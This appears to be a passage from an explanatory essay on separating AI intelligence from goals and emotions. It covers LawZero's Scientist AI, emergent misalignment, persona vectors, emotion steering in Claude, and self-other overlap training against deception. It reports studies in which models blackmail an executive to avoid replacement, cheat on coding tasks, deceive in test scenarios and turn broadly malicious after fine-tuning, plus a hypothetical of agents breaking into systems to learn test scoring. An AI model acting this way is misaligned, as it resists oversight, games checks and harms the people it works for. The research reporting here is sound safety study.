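2. *Explain the claims.* The system has to consider "the Earth is flat" as one possible reason why someone wrote it, alongside others, such as that the writer was mistaken. It thereby learns to estimate what is true as well as what people say.
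3. *Aim for the probability that the evidence supports.* The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability of a statement after starting from broad initial assumptions and taking all the data into account.
4. *Ignore the consequences.* Training never rewards the system for what happens after someone uses its answers. LawZero calls this *consequence invariance*.

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 30%. The system would answer 60%, the average. Fornasiere and colleagues say it would have no drive to find out which theory was right.

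Consequence invariance is hard to achieve because a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a trusted AI estimates the chance that a bank will fail. If its estimate is 5%, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5%, but if its estimate is 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 90%. Both answers are accurate. A system rewarded for how its forecasts turned out might therefore learn to influence events by giving whichever answer made the future easier to predict.

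LawZero's solution is to ask only hypothetical questions during training, such as "If you answered 90%, how likely would the bank be to fail?" Separate code, with rules that people can inspect, then selects which answer to release. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

### LawZero's safety argument

Even if the finished predictor would have no goals, training might accidentally produce one that did. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is very unlikely. They consider serious harms that would need many coordinated errors, such as a predictor repeatedly calling the steps of a dangerous plan safe. Their main result has this form:

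chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were instead a trillion, the limit would be 1, which doesn't rule anything out.

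Bengio uses the board game Go to explain why R should be tiny. If only about one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, the chance of winning with random moves is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Similarly, a predictor would be very unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan by accident.

But Go programs do find those winning moves, because training rewards winning. The rarity of dangerous predictors therefore protects people only if training doesn't search for them, so the argument depends heavily on C being small. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because training contains no signal about consequences. They do not prove this, and dangerous predictors might happen to share some feature that training favours.

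The estimate of R could also be wrong. A single mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of software is harmless, could cause thousands of errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors hardly affected the training score. They propose testing whether information available during training can identify predictors that behave dangerously in simplified cases.

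The result covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not unintentional mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build using the predictor. The paper also specifies what the data-labeling software must achieve but doesn't provide a finished version. So the result suggests the design is worth testing, but it isn't evidence that a working system is safe.

Bengio says in his talk that in humans "we can't disentangle our agency and our desires" from our understanding, and he does not rely on unusual people to support his plan for Scientist AI. The professor with auto-activation deficit is a partial exception, but he lost most of his desires only after decades of learning. Scientist AI would have to become intelligent without ever having desires, and no human case shows that this can happen.

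### Objections to Scientist AI

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that an AI without goals could still give dangerous answers. If asked how to cure cancer, such an AI might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the research. LawZero's design has a safety check that withholds answers likely to cause harm, but the check would have to detect that this agent was dangerous. The risk is realistic because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the plan, lists helping to build even smarter AI among the main uses of Scientist AI.

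The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins argues that a machine modelled on the cortex would be as harmless as a map on a table. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes replies that "a cortex by itself was never the plan", because developers will attach something that gives it goals. Bengio's team has thought more about this than Hawkins has, and would put any goals in separate code that people can inspect and have the predictor check proposed actions for harm. However, their safety argument doesn't show that the combined system would be safe.

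The forum post also argues that an AI that only reads will fall behind one that explores, and may never learn what causes what. Suppose patients who take a drug die more often than those who don't. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. A researcher can find out which by randomly assigning the drug, but someone who only reads the records may be unable to tell.

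One commenter replied that an AI could assume that causes usually come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that such a system would only index what humans already know. This seems too pessimistic, because records of past experiments contain information about causes, and a good theorist can draw conclusions from them that the experimenters missed. But some new questions will need new experiments. Bengio and colleagues would leave these to people or to the separate code, which can also search databases and use other tools. The predictor might then understand the world without wanting anything, but only because people or the separate code ran the experiments it needed.

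### Whether an AI needs curiosity

Byrnes thinks an AI that learns the way the brain does will need a curiosity drive, at least at first. He cites the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which AI programs learned to win after researchers gave them a form of curiosity. A program that hasn't learned anything can't predict which information will be useful, so something has to make it explore.

Curiosity alone may not be enough for an AI to understand the world. Byrnes imagines an AI that spends forever finding deeper patterns in cloud shapes and never takes an interest in people or technology. He suspects it would also need a drive to pay attention to things like human speech. He thinks its designers could probably turn the curiosity off once the AI knew a good deal about the world, because an AI trying to invent a better solar cell would by then have learned that looking for new information helps.

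The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that a superintelligent AI probably wouldn't feel curious. It could calculate the value of information instead. In one of their examples, someone notices an odd patch of dirt and digs there out of curiosity. If digging takes $5 worth of effort and has a 1% chance of turning up $1,000, the expected gain is $10, so a mind that felt nothing would dig too. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected gain would be $1, and it wouldn't dig.

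Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could use calculation instead of curiosity to decide what to investigate. It could study how often odd things have turned out to be useful and set aside some time for investigating them. This is their reply to the usual objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee. They also argue that an AI without curiosity would have no reason to give itself any. An AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes, for example, would see that time spent enjoying discoveries meant fewer cubes. They consider calculation the most likely outcome but not certain, and allow that language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

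The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Byrnes is mainly discussing how a mind gets started, while Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing one that is already extremely capable. Both sides think that a capable mind could look for information purely as a means to an end. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how an AI with no experience would know what is worth investigating.

Systems that learn from human records may avoid this problem, because curious people have already done much of the exploring. Scientist AI, for example, would learn from experiments that people had wanted to do. If it succeeded, it would show that a machine can become intelligent without curiosity of its own, but not that a civilisation could have gained the same knowledge without any.

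### Machines that act only when prompted

A chatbot is a little like the professor, since both can have abilities that they don't use unprompted. But the professor was awake between questions, while a chatbot does no computation between requests that could correspond to thinking or to an empty mind.

The professor and a language model can also differ greatly in what they do after a prompt. The professor gave a short answer and fell silent again, but a language model connected to tools can work through a long task from a single instruction. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model trained only to predict text has no goals as a predictor, but that developers can easily give it some through further training or the software around it.

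Russell's robot would also do nothing until someone asked for coffee, but the danger in his example begins once it has a task. Waiting for instructions is therefore not enough to make a machine safe. Unlike the young woman from Corsica, who just stayed on her bench, an AI agent told to wait there might first make sure that nobody could move it.

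## Experiments that change dispositions in AI models

Nobody tested EVR's intelligence before his operation, so his doctors had to judge his earlier ability from his school record and career. Researchers who study AI models can instead copy a network, change the copy, and give both versions the same tests. They can also try hundreds of changes on the same network, whereas neurologists have to work with whatever injuries their patients have.

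There are two main ways to make such a change. *Fine-tuning* is extra training on a fairly small set of examples, and it alters the network's connections. *Steering* leaves the connections alone and alters the network's internal activity while it runs. This activity is a long list of numbers, h. If researchers have found a direction v that goes with anger, for example, they can replace h with

h′ = h + αv

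where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the model away from anger.

These experiments test causal separability by changing a model's dispositions and checking whether it keeps its abilities. A disposition here means a tendency to respond in certain ways, whether or not the model feels anything. Stanford's Luo Lab points out that researchers can inspect every component of a language model, but considers it debatable whether the results can teach us about emotion in brains.

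### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. Afterward, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. If traits in models were independent, the training should have changed only how the model wrote code.

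Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers, but not when trained on correct answers about the same subjects. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers rewarded wrong answers without showing it any examples. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes took on a different character, such as a "bad boy". But models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly malicious.

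To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten strongly affected misalignment, most of all one they named the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In the model trained on insecure code, fine-tuning on 200 good examples removed the misalignment completely. The bad training had probably made an existing tendency more active, since a model that had lost its knowledge of how to behave would presumably need more than 200 examples to relearn it.

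Some features also became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that making some of them more active again could realign the model too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison using four smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for the others.

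The bad advice also made the models less coherent. They gave incoherent answers 4% to 18% of the time, compared with 1% to 8% for the copies trained on good advice. But a general breakdown of the network doesn't fully explain the misalignment, because the most misaligned model, a Gemma model trained on bad medical advice, gave incoherent answers only 5% of the time. Coherence is a weak test of ability, though, because a model can write clear sentences and still have become worse at mathematics.

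In all four models, the features that became less active included some for refusing harmful requests and some for empathetic language. A feature that responds to empathetic language may only reflect how the model is about to phrase its answer, so lower activity doesn't necessarily mean that the models lost empathy, or that they ever had it.

### Persona vectors and their cost

Anthropic's work on *persona vectors* tried to control one trait at a time. The method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts with a plain-language description of a trait. Software uses the description to produce two sets of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The persona vector is the model's average internal activity for the first set minus its average for the second.

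Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, used it to study malice, flattery and making up facts in a Qwen model with about 7 billion connections and a Llama model with about 8 billion. Steering towards a trait's vector strengthened that trait. When fine-tuning had strengthened a trait, steering away from its vector weakened it again but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 academic subjects.

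The earlier loss probably came from the steering itself rather than from some intelligence depending on the unwanted trait. In another experiment, they steered the model *towards* the trait during the harmful fine-tuning, then stopped once training was over. Because the steering already supplied the trait, the training did less to build it into the model's connections. The finished model showed less of the trait and kept nearly all of its MMLU score.

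Experiments with emotions also show that the harm to a model's abilities depends on what researchers change and how. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards joy left its writing fluent, but steering it towards anger produced garbled profanity. By contrast, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering the features seven models use to infer emotions barely changed their scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU. The average score was 0.74 both before and after, and no model's score on any test moved by more than 0.01. Because those features are used to recognise emotions, this result is more about cognitive empathy than dispositions.

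### Emotion representations in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied a much more capable system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and, for each one, told the model to write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then filtered the results to remove patterns unrelated to emotion, which left 171 *emotion vectors*.

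The vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising only the dose from a safe amount to a dangerous one made the "afraid" vector more active.

They also affect which tasks the model chooses. The researchers offered it pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the model had chosen an activity half the time over some alternative, a rise of 212 points would mean choosing it

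1 / (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the time. A fall of 303 points would bring this down to about 15%. In Damasio's theory, feelings similarly mark options as good or bad, though a language model has no body to produce them.

Steering also had large effects on misconduct. In one fictional scenario, the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that it could blackmail the executive responsible. Across a set of such scenarios, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research, says that this was an early version and that the released model rarely does this. When the researchers applied pushes one-twentieth the size of the network's usual activity, steering towards "desperate" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%.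 Steering in the opposite direction on either vector reduced it to zero.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. When they steered it strongly towards desperation, it cheated about 70% of the time, compared with about 5% when they steered it strongly away. In some runs where desperation led to cheating, the model's written reasoning was calm and methodical, so reading a model's writing doesn't reliably reveal this kind of influence.

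Pushing the model slightly towards anger made blackmail more common, but a stronger push led it to reveal the executive's secret to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten him with. An emotion can therefore impair planning in a model that otherwise plans well. This partly supports Damasio and Gros, who think that emotion and practical reasoning are closely connected, but it doesn't show that planning needs emotion.

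When the researchers steered the model away from nervousness, it blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. This may be because nervousness goes with hesitating before doing something wrong in the text the model learned from. Fearless people are not necessarily callous, since neither SM nor Jo Cameron is known for mistreating anyone.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels them. The same vectors also activate for the emotions of users and fictional characters, and they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that these patterns are too unlike biological emotion. Fear simultaneously changes what an animal notices, how fast it decides and what it is motivated to do, whereas Claude's vectors change its output without reorganising the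 system in this way. The objection is a good reason not to equate the "desperate" vector with human desperation, but it does not cast doubt on the measured effects on Claude's behaviour.

### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tests the idea that a model might deceive less if it processed information about others more like information about itself. The researchers work at AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research. They cite brain scans of kidney donors, which show unusual overlap between the processing of self and others, and studies that found less overlap in people with psychopathic traits.

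They trained models on pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one, "you" plan to steal an object and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. The training reduced the difference between the network's activity in the two cases, as measured by

loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

where A_self and A_other are the lists of activity at one layer of the network.

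In the test, the model had to recommend a room to Bob after being told that it wanted to steal an expensive object itself. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counted as deception. The table shows how often each model did this and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests how well models answer general questions and requests.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
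|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Just asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The training lowered the two larger models' general scores by about 5% but did not measurably lower the smallest model's. All three could still distinguish what Bob believed from what they knew, although CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95%. So the models don't seem to have become honest just by losing the ability to distinguish themselves from others.

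A simpler explanation is that the models learned a habit of naming the room with the valuable object. That is the sensible answer in the sentences about "yourself", and the training pushed the answer for Bob towards it. The two larger models also became honest in a treasure hunt and an escape room that the training had not covered, which is evidence against a very narrow habit. But Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of the treasure hunts and 59% of the escape rooms. For Gemma, the researchers' first measure of overlap didn't change, and they found an increase only in a different part of the network, so it is less certain that greater overlap caused its honesty.

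In a separate experiment, a simple program earned rewards for luring another program into a trap. After overlap training, it moved much like a program that had never had a reason to deceive, although it still received the same rewards. The researchers could also tell honest programs from deceptive ones by measuring their overlap alone.

AE Studio ran all these tests itself, on short invented scenarios. Carauleanu and colleagues say they still need to try the method on more realistic tasks and on models that have learned to hide their intentions. Independent replications would also help, especially if they trained a copy of the model directly to name the right room, to test whether overlap adds anything beyond that training.

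Even if the method works, it makes models honest but not necessarily concerned for others. The retrained models told a burglar where to find the valuables, which helped him at the owner's expense. The brain scans of kidney donors don't necessarily show concern either.

### Reading feelings and caring about them

Language models are good at working out what people feel. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six of them five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as how best to respond to an upset colleague. The models got 81% right on average, compared with 56% for people who took the same tests in earlier studies. These are high scores for cognitive empathy, but they aren't evidence that the models care about people.

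Choices that require giving something up might be better evidence of concern. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,159 adults with four language models in a game about fairness. One player divides 30 points between themselves and someone else. An observer with 10 points can give up as many as 9, depending on the round, to take away everything the first player kept. The observer gains nothing by doing so.

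The models punished unfair players far more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished a 16–14 split almost as readily as a 20–10 split, and the cost affected most of them less than it affected people. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more when punishment cost more. When the researchers asked the models to report their emotions during the game, most of them punished more often.

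In a person, giving up nine points to punish a cheat would suggest a strong commitment to fairness. A language model has no use for the points, so its choice is more like one it would write for a judge in a story. Asking the model about emotion may also have made it write a more indignant character. The study's 4,068 "agents" were the same four models with different descriptions of who they were supposed to be, so testing that many gives little evidence of how AI systems in general would choose.

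Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated understanding from concern by building simple agents in which they could adjust each one. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, that agent earned 5 and the other got nothing. Each agent predicted what its partner would do and then rated its own options roughly like this:

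value = (1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

λ is the agent's concern for its partner. At 0 it cares only about itself, and at 1 only about the partner.

The payoffs show why prediction isn't enough. Let q be the chance that the partner cooperates. In a single round, defecting earns the agent 1 + q extra points and costs the partner 4 − q. Cooperating is therefore the better option when

λ(4 − q) > (1 − λ)(1 + q), or λ > (1 + q)/5

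If the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, λ has to be above 0.3 for the agent to cooperate. An agent with a λ of 0 will never cooperate on this calculation, however accurately it predicts.

In the simulations over many rounds, too, better prediction didn't make selfish agents cooperate, but two agents with enough concern for each other kept cooperating. When only one agent had much concern, the other exploited it. This result partly follows from how the researchers built the agents, since they represented concern as a separate number. But the simulations do show that such a design works, which is a problem for the view that an agent good at predicting others would automatically become kind.

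### Goals behind harmful conduct

A model's behavior is also weak evidence of what it is trying to achieve. Suppose AI agents taking a cybersecurity test break into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. They might want this information out of curiosity, for its own sake, or because it would presumably help them score better. Either way, they wouldn't need greed, spite or a wish to survive to do something harmful. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid this kind of problem by understanding the world without acting on it.

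### Whether traits move together

Emergent misalignment suggests that traits in models come in clusters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by varying how quickly a model learned from risky financial advice. They hoped to find a version that learned the advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful difference. They also cite earlier work showing that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than in one field only.

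But the clusters are fairly loose. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment varied a lot from question to question. On their larger sets of questions, the retrained model's scores correlated at about 0.30 with those of the model before any training as an assistant. The network's activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. Vetter and colleagues found that different features in one Gemma model produced different kinds of bad answer to the same question, including delusions of grandeur, rigid views about gender and calls for mass mobilisation.

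Persona vectors are further evidence that traits can be changed separately. Later researchers made ten of them, two for each of the Big Five personality traits, and could combine them by adding them together. But in Claude, changing one disposition often changed another. Steering it towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased its flattery of users, and steering it away from them made it harsher. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training for honest criticism given warmly, which would require separating warmth from flattery.

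### What human text contributes

Some of these links between traits probably come from human writing. Language models first learn to predict text, and representing desperation helps them predict what a desperate character will do next. The emotion vectors seem to come largely from this stage. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the pattern of activity in these vectors was similar before and after Claude was trained as an assistant, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The assistant training made vectors for gloomy and reflective emotions more active and vectors for playful emotions less active.

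Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. A model that learns to give harmful advice may therefore start writing as the kind of character who gives it, and in stories such characters usually want power too. However, fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that an AI wrote from the same material did, so the format or wording must also matter.

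Fine-tuning on human writing can also cause misalignment in some conditions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some. This fits another explanation, that fine-tuning partly undoes a model's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that loses its training as an assistant may fall back on other characters in its training data.

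If models learn which traits go together from text, they may learn people's stereotypes instead of the facts. Americans surveyed by Rhoads and colleagues, for example, wrongly expected extraordinary altruists to be unusually outgoing, and a model trained on the respondents' writing might make the same mistake. So a cluster of traits in a language model isn't good evidence that the same traits depend on each other in people, or that they would in a machine trained some other way.

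These models are also closer to EVR than to the two Iowa patients injured in infancy, because they acquired their abilities from text full of human feeling and researchers changed their dispositions afterwards. Some researchers have begun to filter the text that models learn from, which comes closer to testing whether intelligence can develop without a particular disposition. But even the filtered text was written by people who had fears, ambitions and friends.
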